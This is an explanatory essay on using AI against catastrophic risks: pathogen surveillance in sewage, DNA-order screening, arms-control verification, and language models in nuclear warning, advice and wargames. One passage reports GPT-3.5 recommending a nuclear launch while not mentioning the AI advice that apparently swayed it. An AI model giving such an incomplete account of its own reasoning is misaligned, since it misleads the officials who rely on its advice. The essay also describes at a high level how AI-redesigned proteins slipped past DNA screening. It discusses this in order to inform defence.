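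Contact tracing is much easier with 880 cases than with 10,000. Suppose a city has 300 contact tracers who can each handle one case a day. They can get through 880 cases in about three days, but 10,000 would take them more than a month, during which an unchecked outbreak would double eight more times. So for two weeks' warning to help, the city needs not only a sequencing machine but also tracers, somewhere for people to isolate, a test for the new virus that laboratories can produce quickly, and an official with the authority to act before anyone is certain.

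The same arithmetic helps in deciding what to improve. SecureBio's fastest result took seven days from collecting the sample to notifying the local health partner, and it thinks heavy investment could eventually reduce this to three. The four days saved are one doubling time in this outbreak, so the number infected would be halved. Detecting the virus at 0.01 per cent of the population instead of 1 per cent would gain nearly 27 days. In Grimm and colleagues' most favourable case, this would cost about $1.8 million more per site each year, which seems cheap for a large city but far too expensive for a thousand small ones.

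Detecting the "stealth" virus that resembles HIV two weeks sooner would help much less. If infections doubled every 60 days, it would reduce them by only 15 per cent. But hospitals might take many months to notice such a virus, and detecting it six months sooner would reduce infections by a factor of 8. Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*, found a similar pattern in a model based loosely on a deployed military force. Sampling the environment improved detection most, but its advantage over waiting for sick patients shrank when the disease spread very easily or made most infected people ill.

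Someone also has to interpret each alarm. *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026), from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gives three examples. Anthrax in the sewage of Uvalde, Texas, is unremarkable because the bacterium lives in the environment there. Nipah virus in Nashville is probably a laboratory error, so the laboratory should test again. If a bird flu genome contains engineered sequences, an expert should review it immediately. No standard system makes these distinctions in real time, and AI could plausibly help by checking each result against local geography and recent laboratory work.

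Without that context, alarms can mislead. By 2011, BioWatch, an American programme that samples city air for biological weapons, had raised dozens of alarms. None was related to bioterrorism or human illness, according to the National Academies' *BioWatch and Public Health Surveillance* (2011). Even a correct alarm may not reach the right person. Adalja and colleagues found that some airport programmes don't routinely send their results to the nearest city.

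### Checking orders for DNA

Companies that sell synthetic DNA can stop some attacks before there is any virus to detect. A supplier compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it checks the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. A false alarm does fairly little harm here. It delays a biologist and leads to a few extra emails, whereas armed police were sent to a boy after his bag of crisps was mistaken for a gun.

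Screening against databases works less well if AI can redesign a dangerous protein so that its sequence no longer resembles the original. Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project* summarises a study, published in Science in October 2025, that tested this with four commercial DNA companies. Microsoft's *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* reports that screening missed thousands of AI-designed variants. Jacob Beal, a developer of one of the screening tools, recalled in The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, his alarm when he tried 10,000 altered versions of a toxin and the tool caught almost none of them.

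Before publishing, the researchers helped the developers update their tools. In a second trial, the tools caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade site GlobalSpec. The sequences were computer predictions, so nobody knows how many of the missed 3 per cent would produce a working toxin.

Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, describes a further test of how four updated tools handled AI-altered sequences in short fragments. Two reliably detected fragments of only 50 letters without further changes, which is better than the standard in the American screening framework, and upgrades improved the other two. This is good news, but Horvitz worked on both studies, and a test by people who had no part in the repairs would be more convincing. He thinks developers urgently need other approaches because AI design will keep improving.

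One alternative is to screen DNA sequences by what they do instead of what they look like. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, explains that the American government's standard is due to change in this way on 13 October 2026. Predicting function is a task for AI and is much harder than finding a match. At the beginning of October, the government still hadn't issued its promised guidance on how companies should do it.

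Better screening software doesn't help if a DNA supplier never runs it. Gammack, an industry executive, argues in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the law should require screening, because a company that skips it can win orders from those that don't. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* criticizes the policy for leaving out those who don't receive federal grants. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would close this gap by having the commerce secretary require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, as Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains.

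The proposal has unusually broad support. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory and to require suppliers to keep records. Without records, someone whose suspicious order failed at one company could try another that didn't know about the first attempt. An American law couldn't bind a laboratory abroad, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks foreign suppliers might adopt screening anyway to keep their American customers.

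Some laboratories can already make DNA on their own machines, so there is no order to check. The AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) describes the proposed remedy, in which equipment makers vet buyers. This is weaker than checking each order, because the seller checks the buyer only once and the machine may then run for years under several owners.

### Silos and data centres

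Arms inspectors prefer to count things that are hard to hide. In 2021 two American researchers, Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis, found about 120 missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert by studying commercial satellite images. They couldn't tell how many would ever contain a missile.

AI makes this kind of search much faster. An analyst examining ten square kilometres of imagery a minute would need about eight working years to cover China once. Software can compare each new image with the last and mark the places that have changed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists, lists support for verification among the lower-risk uses of AI around nuclear weapons. It also warns against gradually extending such systems to more sensitive decisions. A state that can count a rival's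 missiles may also be better able to target them.

AI can't replace inspectors if the host country refuses to admit them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Software for verifying nuclear arms limits has been improving, but the two largest arsenals are no longer under any such limits.

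A treaty on advanced AI would probably concentrate on computing facilities. Barnett and Scher note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which makes such projects fairly visible. Each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws more than a kilowatt, so a site with 100,000 of them needs well over 100 megawatts. Its substations and cooling equipment are easy to see from above. A site with 1,000 chips uses about as much power as a large office building and could look like one.

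Nobody can tell from a satellite image whether chips are training a forbidden model or running a permitted one for customers. Barnett and Scher want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, but even they list how to monitor known facilities among about 400 open research questions. No treaty limits the size of training runs yet, so no inspector has tried to enforce such a limit against a government that wanted to cheat.

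The specialists at the Federation's meeting also doubted that the world could simply copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Governments developed nuclear technology and still control it tightly, while private companies lead AI development. Inspectors would therefore have to enter buildings full of trade secrets, and the companies would have good commercial reasons to keep them out.

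### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

Structured transparency is meant to overcome this reluctance by using technical means to reveal one fact that both sides have agreed to reveal, while hiding everything else. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes it as a way for parties to detect specific threats from one another, such as the building of dangerous weapons, without the loss of privacy that ordinary surveillance causes.

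New START used a simple method to let inspectors count a missile's warheads without seeing their design. The inspectors chose a missile, the host covered its warheads, and the inspectors counted the covered objects.

A country required by treaty to dismantle warheads could hand over dummies and keep the real ones, so inspectors need to do more than count them. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to tell them apart. The inspectors send a beam of neutrons through the object and count how many reach each detector behind it. These counts would normally reveal the warhead's design, so the country first loads each detector with a secret number of counts, enough to bring the total for a genuine warhead up to an agreed number.

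Suppose the agreed number is 1,000, and a genuine warhead lets 200 neutrons through to the first detector and 700 to the second. The host preloads the detectors with counts of 800 and 300. After the test both read 1,000, so the inspectors learn that the object is genuine but nothing about what is inside. If a dummy let through 350 and 800, the detectors would read 1,150 and 1,100. Real counts vary by chance, typically by about 32 either way at this level, so the inspectors would need longer exposures to catch a dummy that was a closer match.

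A host presenting a dummy warhead might try to cheat by loading the detectors to match it. To guard against this, the host has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors toss a coin to decide which set goes behind the object being tested and which goes behind a warhead they picked from a deployed missile, which is presumably real. If the host has loaded one set for the dummy and the other for the real warhead, there is a 50% chance that the coin toss puts each set behind the wrong object, giving wrong totals. After ten rounds with fresh detectors, the chance of cheating undetected is 1 in 1,024.

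Inspectors could check a data centre in a similar way. The operator would keep encrypted records of the computing work and give the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each record, so that nobody could alter one later without being detected. The inspectors would choose records at random, and a sealed computer would repeat the work and display only "match" or "no match". If 5 per cent of the records were false, 60 checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one in a thousand were false, the inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. The checks would not reveal a data centre that the operator had never declared.

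Structured transparency isn't ready for most of these jobs. The warhead method has worked in a laboratory on metal cubes, but no treaty has used it. 80,000 Hours groups the idea with other AI tools for making decisions and calls the whole area immature. Both sides would also have to trust the equipment. The host would worry that it secretly stored the design, and the inspectors would worry that the host had rigged it to always show "match". Two suspicious governments can take a neutron counter apart and agree on how it works. Doing the same with a neural network would be much harder, so using AI to judge the evidence might make an agreement harder to reach.

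Sewage monitoring could use the principle sooner. Metagenomic sequencing can pick up human DNA, and Adalja and colleagues worry that the results could reveal how common HIV or drug use is in a neighbourhood. Laboratories can already remove much of the human DNA before sequencing, which also makes viruses easier to find but adds to the cost. A health department could go further by publishing only alarms about an agreed list of dangers and deleting the rest of the data, but then it couldn't search old samples for a virus that nobody had known to look for.

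### Dangerous things made from ordinary materials

None of these inspections would stop someone from exploiting a Type-1 vulnerability, such as Bostrom's hypothetical bomb made of glass, metal and a battery. Supporters of universal surveillance can fairly argue that targeted monitoring protects best against the dangers that were already hardest to produce.

The usual view is that few known catastrophic hazards can be produced from everyday materials alone. Nuclear weapons need fissile material, the most advanced AI needs huge numbers of chips, and most routes to an engineered virus need specialised supplies. Weapons made from everyday materials, such as fertiliser bombs, have killed hundreds of people at a time rather than millions. Cyberattacks are an exception, because an attacker may need only a computer and some software.

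This is good evidence about present dangers but weaker evidence about future ones. If somebody had discovered a cheap way to destroy civilisation with household goods, people might not have survived to add it to the list. Scarcity can also disappear. If the number of chips needed to train a given model halved every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,000 in five years, and inspectors trained to look for giant buildings would be looking for the wrong thing. Similarly, DNA synthesis machines in ordinary laboratories could weaken controls on DNA orders.

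Sewage monitoring is less affected by this problem because it detects the virus itself, so it works equally well whether the attacker used rare or common ingredients. It can help only because an epidemic takes weeks or months to grow, whereas a bomb in a city does its damage before any laboratory could report it.

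## Managing crises with AI: warning, advice and negotiation

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. In that time, officials have to detect an apparent launch, work out whether it is real, brief the head of state and carry out any orders. AI could help at every stage, but a mistake at one stage could carry over into the next before anyone noticed it.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet lieutenant colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. A siren sounded, a large red screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike", and the system rated its confidence as "highest" (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, 2019). Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He doubted the Americans would attack with only five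 missiles, and he knew the system was new and hardly tested (Messmer, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, 2025). It had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. His superiors reprimanded him for not following protocol.

### Floods, storms and missiles

The satellites Petrov was monitoring gave a false warning. Software that compared each flash with the positions of the sun and clouds might have avoided the mistake. Messmer points out that AI can recognise patterns faster than a person and analyse more of the data, which could give leaders more time. But the best evidence that AI improves warnings comes from forecasting river floods and storms.

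In 2024 Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google published a test of an AI flood model that used records from 5,680 river gauges. Many dangerous rivers have no gauge, so they tested the model on rivers whose records were left out of its training. It predicted extreme floods five days ahead about as reliably as the leading global system identified them on the day. The model had learned from thousands of other rivers how rain, snow and terrain generally produce floods.

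Storm forecasts have improved in a similar way. In December 2024 Google DeepMind published GenCast, which produces a range of possible forecasts for the next 15 days. It beat the European weather centre's system, then the best of its kind, on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures. In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, a later DeepMind model's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by about 165 nautical miles on average, according to preliminary figures, compared with about 360 for the main American model. A difference of that size could change which stretch of coast officials evacuate.

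AI is harder to train and test for nuclear early warning than for weather forecasting. Weather models learn from decades of daily observations, and forecasters soon find out whether each forecast was right. Sensors have recorded plenty of test launches but never a nuclear missile attack, and Messmer warns that an AI trained on other kinds of crisis could misread the signals. An enemy could also study a warning system and work out how to blind it or set it off. And because real attacks are so rare, nearly every alarm will be false even if the software is very good.

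Governments would also like to know weeks ahead that a crisis is coming. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test in which people and language models give probabilities for future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. The score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25. In October 2025 superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction, scored 0.081 and the best language model scored 0.101. The institute extrapolated that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Models have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the best may already have caught up.

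Scoring AI forecasts against outcomes would be useful for elections, ceasefires and border clashes, which happen often enough to show who forecasts well. It would be much less informative about the rarest and worst events. Suppose the true chance of a nuclear exchange this year is 0.1 per cent and a model puts it at 1 per cent. This tenfold overestimate worsens the model's expected score on that question by (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. The gap between the superforecasters and the best model is some 250 times larger, so a model could top the rankings and still be badly wrong about nuclear war.

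### Whether to believe the screen

When assessing the alarm, Petrov relied on knowledge that wasn't on his screen. A modern language model could similarly flag that a surprise attack with five missiles makes little sense, list other explanations, and prompt the officer to check whether ground radar had seen anything. It would also be available on every shift, including those where the officer on duty, unlike Petrov, might pass the alarm on. The opposite case, in which the AI raises the alarm and the officer defers to it, is more worrying.

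In an online experiment that recreated that case, 113 people went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had 25 warning indicators and 105 seconds to decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Some of them also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI. In the last crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended striking first. Of the people whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without an AI.

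A third group had seen the AI make an obvious mistake in an earlier crisis, and only 9.1 per cent of them launched. This suggests that letting operators watch the system fail during training would be an easy remedy. But the percentages work out at 11 of 35 people, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44, so a few different decisions would have changed the rates substantially. Most participants had no relevant expertise. Nobody received the same bad advice from a human expert, so the experiment can't show whether people trusted the machine in particular or advisers generally.

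Soldiers may be less prone to automation bias than the general public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found this in a sample from the US Military Academy. Training probably helps. But an officer might work with a reliable system for years, which would build far more trust than four imaginary crises. Messmer recalls that American Patriot air defences shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though human operators were involved.

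The online experiment also tested two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on the same crises in 60 runs, ten for each model in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the last crisis. With an AI adviser that had been reliable, GPT-4 launched in four of ten runs and GPT-3.5 in nine. In five of those nine runs, GPT-3.5 justified the launch without mentioning the advice that had apparently changed its answer. The models of 2026 may behave quite differently. Still, an AI that has read another AI's verdict doesn't provide an independent second opinion, so it would be safer to give each AI the raw data without showing it the other's answer.

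Petrov at least knew that his information came from a machine. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders may not know when AI has shaped what they believe. For example, image software could mistake a lorry for a missile launcher, a language model could summarise the resulting report, and the president's briefing could present the summary as an analyst's conclusion. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many ordinary military networks feed into them. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. That rule would take little effort to follow, but it would not catch errors in tools that nobody associates with nuclear weapons.

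### What language models recommend

If Petrov had believed the alarm, Soviet leaders would have had to choose between retaliating, waiting and trying to reach Washington. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how language models handle choices like these. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear states. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from it. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

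Payne's paper gives the same figure, 95 per cent of games (20 of 21), both for nuclear signalling by both sides (alerts, posturing and demonstrations) and for at least one side reaching the level of tactical nuclear use (nuclear weapons fired on the battlefield). News reports disagree about whether the figure refers to signalling, threats or actual use. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) adds to the confusion because its headline is about signalling but it also quotes Payne giving the same figure for use. The last column below is calculated from Payne's rates for each model and covers all 42 players, two per game.

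| Level reached | Share of games | Share of players |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% (both sides in 95%) | 98% |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 95% | 76% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack or higher | 76% | 43% |

Even the figure for tactical use may be a little too high, because Payne appears to count every move at or above that level, and some higher moves, such as a threat to destroy the enemy's cities, don't involve firing anything. A player who jumped from conventional war straight to such a threat would count as having used nuclear weapons. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times a rule for random accidents raised GPT-5.2's choice to that level.

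GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it reached the level of tactical use in 17 per cent of games and lost every match against another model. With one, it reached that level in every game and won 75 per cent of them. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. But testing GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have made it look very restrained.

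No player ever chose any of the eight concessions available. Nuclear moves rarely made opponents back down. In the paper, opponents de-escalated 25 per cent of the time after nuclear-level moves of all kinds, including signals, and 18 per cent of the time after tactical nuclear use. Payne's own summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), gives 25 per cent as the figure for tactical use.

### How much a game can tell

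The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference, so a cautious player would keep losing ground to a bolder one. A large enough lead won the game. Every nuclear-level move also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that made the move more extreme. The title of the forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* refers to the two all-out wars caused by such accidents, compared with the one that a model chose.

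Panda and Reddie (2026) make a broader objection in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They argue that games between language models provide information about language models but little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They aren't surprised that the models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on being believed, and models learn from those statements.

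This is a good reason not to use the games to predict a war between human leaders, but a weaker reason to ignore them when deciding whether a model should advise those leaders, because the model's habits would then matter a lot. Payne told Axios that models are already "advising and shaping the discussion of human strategists" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

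Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used more realistic questions in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and the researchers put real states in the decision-maker's role. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but chose to make nuclear threats between 8 and 22 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

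Those results are closer to Payne's than they look, because he counted whole games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 31 decisions. If players had a 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use at each decision, 47 per cent of games that long would include it at least once. The scoring rule, the deadlines and the way each side reacted to the other probably explain much of the remaining difference.

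If the models are used as advisers, their inconsistency may be a bigger problem than their aggression. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question about escalation five times, the models gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent of cases, the model chose nuclear use in some of its five answers but not in others. A minister who asked once would see one confident recommendation and not know that another run might have contradicted it. Consistency doesn't guarantee safety, because the most consistent model, Gemini, also chose nuclear use most often.

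The answers also varied with the country being advised. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. A change caused by the language of the conversation is harder to defend. Touchent found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

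The study by Jensen and colleagues is also limited, because its models answered a single multiple-choice question, with no chance to negotiate or ask for more information, and no human experts answered the same questions for comparison. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, *Human vs. Machine*, compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. It found that models could be more aggressive than the experts.

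Leo Keay also thought Payne's scenarios too abstract. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, he describes giving military doctrine and historical cases to a model, then running hundreds of simulations of conflicts such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear weapons tended to appear when one side was about to lose the conventional war. Their use usually stayed limited, though even a limited nuclear war would be catastrophic for the people attacked. He gives no percentages, so his results are hard to compare with the others.

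Officials who want a model's advice anyway could ask each question many times, with and without a deadline, and see how much the answers vary. They could also require every list of options to include a serious way to back down, since the models Payne tested never chose one.

### Talking to the other side

In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a rocket off the coast of Norway that resembled a missile from an American submarine, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin. It was a research rocket, and Norway had told Russia about the launch beforehand, but nobody had passed the message to the radar crews. Software that compared each alarm with recent launch notices could have matched the rocket to Norway's notice in seconds. Such clerical work may be one of the best uses of AI in a nuclear crisis, because a person can quickly check the match by reading the notice.

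Research on AI as a mediator has mostly dealt with milder disputes. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues published a study of the "Habermas machine", named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of small groups each wrote their opinion on a divisive political question. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system chose the draft with the broadest predicted support, the members criticised it, and the first model revised it.

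More than 5,000 people in Britain took part. They preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about 8 percentage points. The human mediators were other participants rather than professionals, so beating them by this margin is a fairly modest success.

Later work has moved closer to real disputes. Tan, Westermann and colleagues tested language models on 50 written disputes. Judges who didn't know which messages came from a model rated the models' messages at least as good as the human ones in 84 per cent of cases. In 2025 Jensen's research centre in Washington was developing a model, trained on hundreds of past peace treaties, to help with peace talks over Ukraine. Neither project shows that AI can settle a conflict between armed states.

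Leaders in a crisis routinely bluff about what they would accept, whereas people discussing domestic politics in a study have little reason to lie about their views. An AI mediator that relied on leaders' statements could find common ground that didn't exist. Each side might also suspect that the other had tampered with the mediator. AI could probably do more good in smaller tasks, such as translating a message, pointing out a phrase that sounds like a threat, or drafting a text for diplomats to amend.

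Shanahan worries that an enemy could fake audio or video of a leader making a statement during a crisis. A direct line with codes agreed in advance protects against this better than detection software, which has to be updated every time forgery improves.

American and Chinese specialists have proposed a military hotline for incidents involving AI, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. They fear that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave the other government minutes to decide whether it was under attack. Washington announced a channel for AI incidents after the two presidents met in September 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could help a great deal if the government that answers the call knows what its own system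 has done, but that government may not know during the first hour of an accident.

### More minutes or an earlier deadline

Supporters of AI in early warning hope it will give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. Satellites need two minutes to detect it, officers need eight to assess the alarm and five to brief the leader, and the forces need five to carry out an order. That leaves the leader ten minutes to decide. If AI cuts the assessment to two minutes, the leader has sixteen.

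Leaders would often do best to spend the extra six minutes waiting. Ground radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, and better software can't make it rise sooner. In 1983 the radars never confirmed the satellites' alarm, because no missiles had been launched. A leader with sixteen minutes is more likely than one with ten to have a second kind of evidence before deciding.

A government can easily lose the time it gains from faster assessment. If its rival deploys missiles that arrive in 15 minutes, the leader has only one minute left to decide, even with the faster assessment. Military planners could also set an earlier deadline. A leader briefed by minute 9 instead of minute 15 might face pressure to decide by minute 19, although the order wouldn't have to go out until minute 25. Speeding up the decision in this way would take back the time that the faster assessment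 had given the leader. In March 2025, Shanahan notes, the head of US Strategic Command told a Senate committee that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making".

Before either side attacks, how long a government has to decide depends on what each side thinks the other could do. If a rival's AI can plan an attack overnight instead of in a week, the government has to decide sooner, however quickly its own analysts work. If it buys faster AI to keep up, the rival has a reason to do the same, and neither gains any time to think. Forces that could survive an attack would relieve some of this pressure, because leaders would have less need to decide quickly. AI lengthens decision time most reliably in natural disasters, because forecasting a flood faster, for example, doesn't make it arrive sooner.

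How much of the response to automate depends on the harm a mistake would do. AI could warn hospitals, clear roads and tell people to take shelter before anyone was certain of an attack. In January 2018 officials in Hawaii mistakenly warned people that a missile was on its way, and took 38 minutes to correct the alert. The false alarm frightened many people, but it didn't bring the world closer to war.

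Automating military moves is much riskier. If one country's software put bombers on alert after a false alarm, a rival's satellites would detect real preparations for war, and the rival's software might put its own bombers on alert. The first country would then see real activity that seemed to confirm the false alarm.

### Who decides to launch

According to Jensen and colleagues, all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on this principle in November 2024. India has since repeated it at the United Nations, as The Tribune's *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans* reports.

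Governments have been less willing to accept detailed commitments. According to Shanahan, a draft of the American declaration on military AI called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, citing the South China Morning Post, says that no nuclear-armed state supported a UN resolution on the subject in December 2025 because these states thought its vague language could restrict military development. It also reports that Russia, China and the United States were discussing an agreement around the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. Pravda.Ru isn't a very reliable outlet, and it describes talks rather than a finished text.

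An agreement would need to define "meaningful human control". Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, one of the specialists behind the hotline proposal, wants the two countries to share a definition so that they can't use the same words for different degrees of automation. The agreement would also need a way to check compliance. Inspectors can't use satellites to count software, but they might be able to inspect hardware. Pravda.Ru mentions proposals for mechanical locks that need two people with keys, and for cables that carry data in only one direction, so that an analytical AI could send information to a command centre but couldn't reach the launch system.

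Some governments may be tempted to keep less human control than they promise. A state that fears a surprise attack on its leaders might want a "dead hand", a system that could retaliate even if they were all killed. Payne also cites an experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz, which suggests that people may find a nuclear threat more credible when an automated system backs it, because nobody can back out at the last moment. This automation would also make it much harder to stop retaliation triggered by a false alarm.

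AI is spreading through the systems that inform the decision. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that the room for human judgement is shrinking in the nuclear field too, according to an Associated Press report carried by Lebanon24 (*العالم أمام مفترق طرق.. الأمم المتحدة تحذر من خطر عسكري جديد*). He thinks it is very hard to identify the moment when people lose control, because AI enters through early warning and intelligence.

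Petrov had no authority to launch missiles. His job was to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real, so a promise that covered only the final decision would have allowed the Soviet Union to replace him with software. The Soviet leader would still have made the choice, but with only minutes to decide and a report of five incoming missiles at the highest confidence. In a joint 2022 paper, which Shanahan quotes, the United States, Britain and France went further and promised human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions. If the three governments interpret "informing" broadly, that wording would keep a human in Petrov's role as well as the president's.

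## How better sensing can destabilise rival states

Good early warning gives a government more time to check whether an attack is real. Sensors that can find a rival's missiles before launch are more worrying, because they may allow the government to destroy those missiles. The government might want such sensors only for protection, but its rival can't be sure of that and has to plan for an attack.

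The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a version of this argument in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. Good defences could let a country attack first and then shoot down the few missiles its victim had left. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. No treaty has limited how well one state may track another's submarines.

### When striking first looks safer than waiting

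Crisis stability depends largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Bostrom recounts that American war plans leaned much more towards a pre-emptive strike before both superpowers achieved a reasonably secure second-strike capability in the mid-1960s. Submarines helped most, because hardly anyone believed that an attacker could destroy them all at once. Keeping bombers permanently in the air also protected them, but it was expensive and made accidents more likely. Hardened missile silos could guarantee retaliation if a country built enough of them, but that many missiles might also be able to disarm the other side.

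In his "safe first strike" scenario, Bostrom imagines that technology had turned out differently. Missile submarines are easy to track, and one nuclear explosion destroys other nuclear weapons over a much wider area. Launches are so hard to detect that a country can't fire its own missiles before the enemy's arrive. Whichever side attacks first survives more or less unharmed, or at least believes it will, since Cold War planners largely ignored nuclear winter. Two governments that both want peace could still go to war because each fears the other is about to attack.

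A simple calculation shows how this fear works. Let c1 be what it costs a state to strike first, including the damage from any retaliation, and let c2 be what it costs to be struck first. Peace costs nothing. If the government puts the chance of an attack at p, waiting has an expected cost of p × c2, while striking first costs c1. Striking first therefore looks cheaper when:

p > c1 / c2

Suppose c2 is 100. While the rival's submarines and mobile missiles are well hidden, most would survive a first strike and retaliate, so c1 is 90 and the threshold is 0.9. The government would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that an attack was coming to justify striking first. If new sensors make most of the hidden weapons trackable, less retaliation would follow a first strike. If c1 falls to 30 as a result, the threshold falls to 0.3, even though the rival is no more hostile than before.

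The rival's fear then matters too. Suppose the leaders of one state think there is a 10 per cent chance that the other wants a war, and that otherwise there is a 25 per cent chance it will attack out of fear. They would put the total chance of an attack at 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.25, or 32.5 per cent. With the threshold at 90 per cent they wait, but at 30 per cent they attack. The other state's fear would then have been justified, even if its leaders had wanted peace all along.

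The calculation treats the choice as now or never, but a government can usually wait another hour, send its submarines to sea or call the rival's leaders. It also assumes that the attacker knows c1. If leaders are only 80 per cent sure that the tracking works, and the cost of striking first is 30 if it does and 90 if it doesn't, the expected cost is 42 and the threshold rises to 0.42. Leaders may also find killing millions of people unthinkable whatever the sensors show. We could include their horror in c1, but nobody knows what number to give it.

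If only one state can track the other's weapons, the weaker state still gains little by attacking first, because the stronger state's submarines would survive. But the weaker state has good reasons to disperse its weapons, let local commanders fire them, or launch as soon as a warning arrives. The Federation of American Scientists warns that AI may erode some countries' ability to retaliate and push them to use their weapons before an attacker destroys them. A paper by Austin Long of MIT, also published by the federation, describes Perimetr, a semi-automated Soviet "dead hand" that someone had to activate before it could enable a launch.

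### Finding every missile

*The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, is the best-known argument that hiding nuclear weapons is getting harder. It argued that computers had made weapons more accurate and targets easier to find. It estimated that an American land-based missile warhead had about a 54 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and more than 74 per cent in 2017. For warheads launched from submarines, the estimated chance rose from 9 per cent to 80 per cent. Hardening therefore protects silos much less than it used to, and a state that can't rely on it has to hide its missiles or keep moving them.

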